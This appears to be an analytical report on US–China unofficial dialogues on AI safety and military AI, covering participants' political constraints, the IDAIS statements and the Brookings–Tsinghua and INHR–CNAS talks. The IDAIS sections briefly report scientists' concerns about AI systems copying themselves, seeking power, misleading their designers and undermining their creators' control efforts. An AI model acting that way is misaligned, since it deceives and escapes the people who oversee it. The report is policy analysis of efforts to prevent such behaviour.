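Staff of Chinese public institutions commonly need their employer's approval to travel abroad for work. In early 2025, the authorities went further with AI specialists, telling leading entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips.

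According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, where many of the leading companies are based, warned AI executives about travelling to the US. There was no formal ban, and an informal warning is harder to trace than a ban. If a Chinese expert declines an invitation to California, the convener may never learn whether the reason was a warning or a scheduling conflict.

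The warnings were about the United States, not about foreigners in general. Less than a month before the press reported them, Chinese experts went to Paris to launch CnAISDA, and a vice-premier attended the main summit. A dialogue in Shanghai, Singapore or Europe can therefore probably attract a wider range of Chinese participants than one in San Francisco. But at any venue, a researcher who knows that officials are worried about leaks has good reason to talk about risk in general and say nothing about a particular laboratory's models.

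Chinese scholars publish proposals on policy towards the United States. Concordia AI collected several from around the time of Trump's visit in May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, and cautioned that they were not official policy. Xiao Qian of Fu's centre at Tsinghua criticized the idea of an "AI race" and asked for narrow cooperation, such as exchanges on how to test models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted exchanges on testing but, speaking for her country as much as for herself, wrote that China would not accept American rules for assessing risk.

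Zhao Hai, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called for new official talks on AI in January 2026, four months before the government announced them. He may have reached this position before his government did, or he may have been helping it prepare for the talks. In either case, he and the others were arguing for dialogue, which the government turned out to want, so their articles don't show what would happen to a scholar who argued that China should slow its own AI development in exchange for American concessions.

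### American participants

The American government constrains participants differently. Many are former officials, such as Beran and Shanahan, and some duties continue after they leave office. For a year after leaving a senior post, a former official may not help a foreign government influence American officials. Anyone who had access to the most sensitive intelligence must usually submit writing on related subjects for review before publishing it, and this duty lasts for life. The review is meant to protect secrets and doesn't require agreement with official policy, but it can delay an article or remove passages.

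Former officials who keep a security clearance also have to report foreign travel and continuing contacts with foreigners. The clearance matters to people who hope to return to government or to advise companies with defence contracts. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter during the 2020 election campaign. They had signed it as private citizens, so the revocations gave other former officials a reason to be careful about what they say. The signatories could still publish and travel.

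Think tanks can also depend on governments for money. RAND, which advises on defence and technology, gets most of its funding from the federal government and runs Pentagon-sponsored research centres. Other institutes take gifts from foreign governments. In 2014, the New York Times reported that Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution's centre in Qatar, had been told at his job interview not to criticize the Qatari government in his papers. Qatar was a large donor to Brookings, which denied that donors influenced its research. A participant may therefore be much freer to criticize Washington than to criticize a third country that funds their institute.

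The United States can also restrict who attends such meetings. In July 2025, the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a large annual conference, saying that the forum's values did not match its own. Days later, it suspended its staff's participation in think-tank events while it reviewed which ones they could attend. The order applied to Pentagon employees, so professors and retired officers could still go. But a meeting needs serving officials to count as track 1.5, and a department that approves events according to their values can choose which conveners get those officials.

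Ties to companies are more conspicuous on the American side. Dan Hendrycks, who signed the July 2025 statement along with Tse, runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and also advises xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advises the firm, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, joined a meeting with Shanghai's party secretary that month. A company can want things from a dialogue that its government does not, such as market access or rules that suit its products. A tie to a company can also be an indirect tie to the state if the company has government contracts. In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI.

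Participants on both sides face constraints, but the Chinese participants face tighter ones. An American professor with private funding can oppose the government's China policy in print and still attend the next dialogue. It is much less certain that a professor in Beijing could do the same, because their employer, passport and advisory posts all depend on the party-state.

### The people foreigners can meet

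Sheehan noticed that the Chinese people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to deal with them. He was writing about official talks, but the problem is at least as serious for unofficial ones.

The Cyberspace Administration is Sheehan's clearest example. It decides which tests a Chinese model must pass before release, and it answers to a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Dialogue participants who wanted to change how China tests frontier models would need to convince the agency's officials. But the agency focuses mainly on domestic matters and developed around the control of online content. As far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

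Xue speaks to international audiences with ease, and about 80 per cent of the students on the master's programme he heads come from abroad. He can advise the State Council, but he can't order a company to do anything. A convener who invites the most fluent and approachable experts will therefore tend to get people who have to persuade others at home to act. They may be freer to think aloud than a regulator, but the American participants may overestimate the effect of these experts' agreement.

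### Who is using whom?

CnAISDA can be read as a victory for experts who persuaded a reluctant state to take AI risk seriously. Singer and colleagues lean toward this reading when they call CnAISDA "a significant victory" for people who had long warned of catastrophe, and the record gives them some support. Fu led work on AI principles in 2019 that called for AI to be controllable, and Zeng signed a statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, before any country had a safety institute. Both held these concerns before the government needed someone to send abroad. CnAISDA's founding document also calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", whereas France and India had announced institutes a few weeks earlier without mentioning loss of control of AI.

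CnAISDA can also look like a way for the state to get into meetings abroad. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. CnAISDA did not test models itself or set rules for Chinese companies, although party leaders had called for a supervision system. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. In July 2025, a Chinese industry alliance's voluntary safety commitments were republished under CnAISDA's name. The new version added a promise to join global dialogues and dropped references to specific frontier technologies, such as AI agents. In her article on the launch, Fu also defended open-source models, a Chinese strength, against warnings from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

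There is little evidence that the experts have since influenced China's leaders. In April 2025, the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI and warned of "unprecedented risks". Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that CnAISDA's circle may have influence. But the expert who briefed the session was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. He had not spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before, and he is not among the leaders named on CnAISDA's website.

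The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The experts wanted an institute because they were worried, and they got one when foreigners made it useful to the state. The state let the institute speak abroad but gave it no power over Chinese companies. When these experts warn of catastrophe in a dialogue, they probably mean it, since most of them gave the same warning before it was useful to Beijing. Their silence is harder to interpret. If they never ask for binding limits on Chinese laboratories, they may think such limits unwise, or they may know that the government did not back them to call for limits.

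## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng have asked for binding limits on AI developers, including Chinese ones, in statements they signed with Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS met five times between October 2023 and April 2026. Its organisers publish the statements and the signatories' names. Few track-two dialogues do that, so outsiders can check more about IDAIS than about most others.

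### How the series works

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. They were Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, organised the event with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

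Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to set up that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI. FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (May 2025) announced that the forum had become an independent non-profit, though FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to late 2024. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity. The two organisations are legally separate but have much the same purpose.

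The forum finds one or more partners for each meeting. The signatory counts in the table come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The London count includes only the four founders, whom Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names among the signatories.

| Meeting | Partners | Signatories | From institutions in mainland China |
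|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 32 | 12 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Lab | 32 | 15 |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | At least 4 | At least 2 |

Both meetings in China had a state-backed partner. Yao is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so one of the founders was a local host in 2025. Hosting probably helps an institution get its people into a meeting. Three current or former heads of BAAI signed in Beijing, and the two Shanghai partners supplied five signatories in Shanghai. But people from all three institutions also signed in Venice, so their participation didn't depend on hosting.

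In Beijing, the participants agreed on their text before meeting senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, they also finished the statement before presenting it to policymakers. This order is better for independence than the practice in CSCAP, where some committees consulted their foreign ministries before commenting on a draft, but it doesn't rule out earlier consultation. The meetings lasted only a few days, so someone probably prepared parts of the texts beforehand, and a participant could have shown a draft to a superior.

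People sign the statements as individuals, and most list their employer. Fu, the former vice-minister, gives only her name. Some signatories probably did little of the drafting. For example, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement although she joined the scientists on the second day. Ong Chen Hui, who also signed it, was a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator. Her presence made the meeting closer to track 1.5 than the series' reputation as a gathering of scientists suggests.

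Seven people signed all of the first four statements: the four founders, Gleave, Heide and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Yao and Zhang therefore repeatedly signed demands for regulation and continued to take part. This partly meets the fourth test, but only if the demands contradicted Beijing's position.

### Money and the choice of subject

The Packard Foundation, an American family foundation, gave the forum $300,000 in 2025 for the dialogues and $150,000 in 2026 for core support, according to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Each grant ran for twelve months. The forum says it takes no money from AI companies, although company employees have signed its statements.

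Private grants like these give neither government an obvious way to end the series. But the two grants came after the first three meetings, so they don't show who paid for those. They also don't show what the state-backed hosts in Beijing and Shanghai contributed. Because the grants are short, the forum must keep persuading donors that the dialogues are worth funding.

The forum exists to reduce extreme risks from AI. Donors who share that concern don't have to dictate an agenda, because they have already chosen to fund talks about catastrophe rather than jobs or discrimination. Experts who dismiss the risk of human extinction are unlikely to be invited, or to accept an invitation. The signatories' agreement that AI could threaten humanity is therefore unsurprising. We learn more from their proposals, since people who share the worry often disagree about regulation.

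### A baseline for the two governments' views

To see whether the scientists were repeating official positions, we need a record of those positions. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide a rough one in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, then rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject.

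The overlap was strong on the reliability of AI systems and on telling users how systems work. It was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, registration, outside audits and model testing, and weak on risk assessments and legal liability. IDAIS has thus mostly worked on subjects where the governments agreed only in part, rather than on reliability, where consensus would have been easier.

The baseline has several defects. Companies wrote 16 of the documents, 13 of them Chinese, and a company's white paper is not government policy. The American side relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The researchers also left out international declarations. They settled disagreements over their ratings by discussion and did not measure how often they disagreed.

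Saad Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. An organisation that promotes dialogue would like to find common ground. If that preference affected the ratings, it probably made the governments look closer to each other, and closer to IDAIS, than they were.

### Oxford and Beijing: registration and red lines

In Oxford, the signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies. They also asked for independent audits of leading developers and for "red lines", with any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. They called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety work in the same proportion. CHAI published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists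 from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), just before the British AI safety summit.

Some of these proposals had official precedents. China already ran a registry of algorithms, and Biden's order required developers of powerful models to report to the government. But neither government had committed to the spending target or to compulsory shutdowns. The scientists also wrote that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades", which was stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration that both governments signed that week.

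The Beijing meeting filled in the red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should do any of the following:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- seek undue power or influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
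- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

They wanted to require developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to world markets.

Premier Li Qiang had spoken of red lines at Davos two months earlier, so the phrase was safe in China, but the content went further. Siddiqui and colleagues found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human control. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 document but removed the passage from a later draft. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals but grouped this with gambling and pornography. The Chinese signatories had therefore endorsed a clearer line on weapons than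 China's standards contained.

Some signatories had a commercial interest in AI, including Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. The proposals would have restricted both companies.

FAR.AI reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines. This is an organiser's account of what unnamed officials said, and their enthusiasm did not commit them to anything. If the account is accurate, the Chinese signatories had taken a position ahead of their government without annoying it, much as Yao did in his speeches.

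### Venice and Shanghai: enforcement and deception

In Venice, the group turned to enforcement, with three main proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). National safety authorities would register models, share incident reports and agree on emergency plans through an international body. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument that a system is safe, before deploying any model above a set threshold. Governments and philanthropists would pay for research into ways of checking safety claims, including those made by other states. The journalist Meaghan Tobin reported that the scientists wanted countries to be able to warn each other without making companies reveal trade secrets.

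By this time, both governments were interested in AI safety. The United States had a safety institute, and Chinese Communist Party leaders had called for a supervision system that July. Neither government had proposed a joint emergency plan or a right to check the other's claims. Siddiqui and colleagues had found little agreement between the two countries on risk assessment, which includes safety cases.

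The Venice signatories also asked states to treat safety as a field for cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". This would have been awkward for the US government, which was restricting chip exports to slow China's AI development, and China could have welcomed it. In Oxford and again in Beijing, the group had demanded that a third of research budgets go to safety. In Venice, it called for funds worth "a significant fraction" of research spending. By then the group had more signatories, including a serving official, which may have made precise figures harder to agree on.

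The Shanghai dialogue focused on deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that other countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. They then met senior Chinese officials and executives, as participants had in Beijing.

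By then, the group was clearly at odds with Washington. The Trump administration avoided the word "safety", and Vice-President J. D. Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing" about it. The Americans who signed had little to fear from disagreeing. Defiance of Beijing is harder to find, because the Politburo had warned of "unprecedented risks" three months earlier. Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked for CAICT. They may have signed with the industry ministry's approval, or simply as specialists who test models.

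Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, took part in the meeting, but IDAIS lists only two of his researchers as signatories, not him. He may have wanted to avoid committing a state-backed laboratory to the text, or the omission could equally be an oversight. Outsiders can see the omission only because IDAIS publishes the names of signatories.

### London: attackers who belong to no state

The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. A month earlier, Heide had led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua for a seminar on AI safety, so the organiser and its main Chinese partners had kept in touch between meetings. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in Chinese and English.

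The participants predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They asked for powerful models to be tested before release, and delayed if the tests found danger, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted countries to share information about attacks, and companies that make synthetic DNA to screen every order so that nobody could use AI-designed sequences to build a pathogen. For the first time in the series, they said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

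The scientists were slightly ahead of Western governments on the timing. CARE's *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc* (2026) reports that in June the "Five Eyes" intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the timeline for AI to transform cyberattacks was "not years, it is months". The agencies may well have been telling the scientists similar things in private. In *Five Eyes on AIs*, a commentary on that warning, the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced operations to remain largely with capable states. That is compatible with the London prediction, which concerned only "certain" state-level capabilities.

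The participants' position on regulation differed from those of both the American and Chinese governments. The American speaker at an international meeting on AI governance that summer emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. China's government promotes open-source AI, and MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) notes that the official statement from its July conference did so again while calling for stronger safeguards on frontier models. The London signatories thought delays especially important for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of such models, so Yao and Zhang were asking for something that could hurt an industry in which China is strong. This is probably the best evidence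 in the series that its Chinese members can depart from their government's preferences, although they did so gently, in a clause that applies to every country and names no company.

The differences between the English and Chinese versions seem more likely to come from haste than censorship. One difference might look political. In English, non-state actors include criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In Chinese, they are actors whom no government has authorised, so a private hacking firm working for a ministry could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. But the translation is also loose where nobody stood to gain. The English refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, and the Chinese to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

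### Chips, armed forces and a pause

The statements leave out the two countries' main dispute over AI, American export controls on advanced chips. The Venice statement mentions chips only as a possible place for devices to help verify an agreement. The signatories have also avoided military AI, although the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks they drew in Beijing would, taken literally, apply to armies and intelligence services. In London, they wrote only about attackers outside government, whom both governments can condemn without giving up anything themselves.

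One explanation is that most of the leading signatories are computer scientists who worry about losing control of AI and have no special knowledge of trade law or military doctrine.

Another possible explanation for leaving out chips is tact. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, the working-paper version of the study by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), openly set aside topics that either country would find too sensitive. It left national-security subjects to the governments' own talks and recommended that track two discuss new approaches to safety. The Venice call to separate safety from strategic competition follows the same principle. If the participants believe in that principle, leaving out chips is consistent with it.

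China's government denounces the export controls on chips, so Chinese scientists could have criticized them without risk at home. Political constraint is therefore a poor explanation for their silence on the subject. A delegation acting on Beijing's instructions would probably have tried to get a sentence about the controls into the statements. Perhaps some members tried and the Americans refused, but the repeated absence of such a sentence counts slightly against the idea that Beijing uses the dialogues to advance its positions.

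Participants' ties to states more plausibly constrain what they say about military AI. A researcher at a Chinese state academy would take a serious risk by criticizing the armed forces in a text published abroad, and an American with a security clearance would have to be careful too. But participants might also stay silent to keep the dialogue focused or out of tact, and outsiders have no good way to tell which of these three reasons applies.

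The signatories have never jointly asked for a general pause in the development of more powerful AI, although some want one. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, the same 2023 letter that Bengio and Russell signed. So at least one Chinese member was willing to go further under his own name than the group did in any of its statements. The consensus statements therefore understate how worried some members are.

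### The closed company meetings in Geneva

In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that mediates conflicts, arranged the talks. They were separate from the official US–China meeting in the same city in May 2024. The participants' names were not made public, and the group published no text.

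A closed meeting of this kind lets a company researcher admit to a weakness in an unreleased model, or a Chinese expert criticize a regulation at home, without having to defend the remark in public later. The Geneva participants may have contradicted their governments more freely than anyone has at IDAIS, but outsiders cannot apply most of the tests to them.

The public can read the proposals that IDAIS members accepted but not the ones they rejected. If a demand is missing from the published text, readers cannot tell whether a Chinese official ruled it out in advance or an American professor persuaded the other members to drop it.

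### Supporters, critics and influence

Supporters argue that scientists can hold productive talks when diplomats can't. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) contends that official efforts at global governance are inevitably political, while exchanges led by scientists have made safety less political in other fields. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Cold War conferences at which Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024) cites the dialogues' statements as part of a "surprising convergence" between China and the West on frontier risks.

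Two of these three have connections to the series. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, was the partner for the Venice meeting, and its president signed the statement. Carnegie's president also signed it, a month before the commentary appeared. Their praise may still be right, but it is weaker evidence than praise from strangers. The selection of subjects also casts some doubt on the argument that science removes politics, since IDAIS has stayed calm partly because its members keep the most political questions out of their texts.

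Critics have paid the series less attention. In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai called the Venice text "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. The scientists could answer that they had listed the dangers in Beijing and referred to that list in Venice, and the Shanghai text partly meets the objection by giving examples of deceptive behaviour. Kraft's complaint about the Asian networks, that organisers keep inviting the same people, is harder to answer. The same seven names appear on four IDAIS statements in a row, though the rest of the list has changed a good deal.

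In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang, one of the founders, claims that governments, "including China", have used the statements to write policies and regulations, but he doesn't name a regulation. The clearest sign of the statements' influence is in CnAISDA's founding document of February 2025, which includes early warning thresholds that the Venice signatories had proposed five months earlier. Those signatories included Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, so the idea seems to have reached China through its own authors.

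## Two US–China dialogues on military AI

IDAIS has kept military AI out of its statements, but two other US–China dialogues deal mainly with it. One is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua. The other is a series of meetings between former officials and experts, including one in Thailand in May 2024. Participants in both say that unofficial talks prepared the ground for agreements between Biden and Xi. If they are right, these dialogues have had more direct influence on governments than IDAIS has been shown to have.

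### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

In July 2019, CISS held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a security conference in Beijing. Brookings then asked Fu for a dialogue on AI and national security, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian recalled in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The first round took place in October 2019.

Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue at Brookings, said he and his colleagues feared an arms race. If each side believed that the other did not understand how AI systems fail, both would be tempted to skimp on safety and deploy weapons early.

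Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, gave a different account at the webinar. He founded the Minderoo Foundation, which pays for part of the dialogue, and he said the dialogue started between himself and an unnamed "very senior leader". Both accounts may be true. But if a donor helped choose the subject, who pays matters even with no government among the funders.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a statement from spring 2024, names Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute as the funders. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, lists another $100,000. The money is private, like the Packard grants to IDAIS, but such funding is scarce. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to all unofficial diplomacy involving the United States.

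Most of the American members left government recently enough to know the people still in it. Colin Kahl, who by January 2025 had led their team for a couple of years, was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under Biden. Ryan Hass and David Edelman worked in Obama's White House. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading American AI companies set up.

Xiao described a pool of more than 20 experts on the Chinese side who hold their own meetings between rounds. Such meetings help a team keep up with the technology and also give it a chance to agree on a common position before it meets the Americans.

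Xiao speaks in several roles, so her American counterparts have to work out when she is giving her own opinion. In June 2026 she explained China's understanding of military AI terms to a UN meeting, drawing on official positions, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva*. Her centre met Brookings for a track-two session that same week. The year before, she had presented the work of CnAISDA in New York, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Attends High-Level Discussion in New York*.

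### Memos, war games and a glossary

The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic, and published nothing about their work for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos. Meserole thought the most useful were those that described how each team believed AI could fail, because they made it harder to claim that the other country didn't understand the danger.

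Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios. She began with simple hypothetical cases, and later Americans and Chinese played games on mixed teams. In a typical case, an AI-enabled weapon makes a mistake during a conventional conflict and the players have to stop the fighting from spreading. Schneider wrote the cases so that the accident could have happened to either country. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams also considered lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous technologies in space and the deep ocean, and large models that support decisions in battle.

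Schneider found that even simple scenarios got people away from their scripts. This helps when participants are linked to states, because a ministry is unlikely to have issued talking points on an invented accident. The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios, so each could see what worried the other from the scenarios it chose. But when a government has no position on a question, outsiders can't tell from a participant's answers whether that person is free to contradict the government.

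The Brookings and CISS teams wrote the glossary because they were using the same words for different things. They took encouragement from the five recognised nuclear powers, which had published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of discussion. At their ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams went through six terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "lethality". They published the glossary in August, and CISS counted three reports on terminology by June 2026.

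For those first six terms, the teams compared definitions that agencies of the two governments had already published, rather than writing a shared one. No participant had to accept a foreign definition or improve on an official one, so the method suits people who can't speak freely. But readers learn the governments' views and very little about the participants' own. The method must also work less well where one government has published little. Schneider said that the United States had published policies on military AI while the dialogue was still waiting for comparable ones from China.

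Xiao and Zhu report "consensus on 25 terms" and remaining differences over how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with a glossary of parallel definitions, unless consensus means that both teams accepted the entries as accurate, or that they sought shared wording for later terms.

In the spring 2024 statement, the teams did state some conclusions of their own, namely that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

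### Can the members disagree with their governments?

The members made a rare public appearance at the January 2025 webinar. The Chinese panellists seemed comfortable disagreeing about technology. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas, and stressed that he spoke only for himself. Xiao replied that Chinese experts debate the question fiercely. But when a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compared, nobody spoke until Schneider said that none of them could speak for either military, and no Chinese panellist addressed the question.

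*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the Chinese team, reports that the dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Most of the criticism in Xiao's essay is of Washington. Sun Chenghao, who discusses weapons in more detail, thinks it unrealistic to ban AI from nuclear command systems altogether and wants the two sides to work out which uses are unacceptable. He also wants to extend the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, starting in track two. He takes little risk in proposing this, because Xi has already endorsed the principle it builds on.

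Xiao went a little further that September. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she writes that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the new official talks, and that this leaves the United States to set many of the topics. The complaint is mild and patriotic, but she made it under her own name and her centre published it on its website. She also asks that researchers not have to worry that joining such discussions will make it harder to travel later, without saying which government they should worry about.

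Hass was blunter about an American failure. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. A CISS fellow would be unlikely to describe a Chinese delegation that way.

### Who ran the Thailand series

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* relies on interviews with retired general Jack Shanahan and an anonymous former senior American official. The article does not name the organisers, but they were almost certainly INHR, a Geneva non-profit with an American parent organisation, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence.

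The dialogue DefenseScoop's sources described matches INHR's dialogue with CNAS on military AI in several details. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (INHR, 2025) states that the INHR–CNAS dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's sources gave almost the same subject as their next theme. They also said they were finishing standards for testing military AI, and CNAS published such standards in December.

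Founders Pledge also funded this dialogue. The funder lists €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks that INHR organised with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). CACDA may therefore have been the Chinese convener, at least for that session, but it is unclear who chose the Chinese members of the main dialogue.

INHR calls the series "trilateral" because the American and Chinese delegations are joined by an international one, whose members come from 13 countries, including Russia and India. INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), for a UN side event in September 2025, named some past participants, including Zhang Ling, a retired associate professor from China's National Defense University, and Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. Because Zhang is retired, her former employer has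 less leverage over her than the ministry has over Kozyulin. DefenseScoop's anonymous source mentioned a remark by "a Chinese official" in one session. If the source meant a serving official, the series has at times been track 1.5.

### From a dead pilot to 22 practices

When Shanahan joined, around 2020, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He said they talked past each other until they wrote their definitions down. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation, has a draft code that came out of a similar two-year process among Chinese, American and other experts. It may be the code that the group Shanahan joined was working on, but nobody has confirmed this. The centre says it aimed to get away from public positions.

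The anonymous official said that the Chinese participants preferred to discuss broad principles, and that the Americans used role-play to show why principles weren't enough. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm causes a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" to accidentally hit the other country's aircraft and kill the pilot. The players quickly saw that in a tense period neither country would believe the attack was an accident unless the armed forces responsible had already been open about how they tested their weapons.

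Discussions could get heated. During a session on acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that 75 per cent safety would be enough and asked whether the cost was "one dead American", a remark few people would risk in a formal negotiation, even as a joke. The official who told the story wasn't sure whether the man was joking.

The group then turned to testing. Before leaving for Thailand, the American members met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices to discuss their plans, and were due to meet them again afterwards. A briefing beforehand threatens independence more than a debriefing does, because officials can suggest a topic or object to a draft while there is still time to change it. There is no evidence that the Pentagon did either. The anonymous official hoped that the Chinese members were talking to their own government in the same way.

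The text took another seven months. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts had discussed for nearly two years. Many are ordinary good engineering, such as testing a system in realistic conditions and retesting it before using it somewhere new.

The practices on accidents are more political. The anonymous official had wanted each side to be able to trust that the other would investigate an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. In the full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), the experts use wording that either military could accept. They only ask governments to "consider establishing standards" for investigations, and they leave open whether anyone from outside the country should take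 part.

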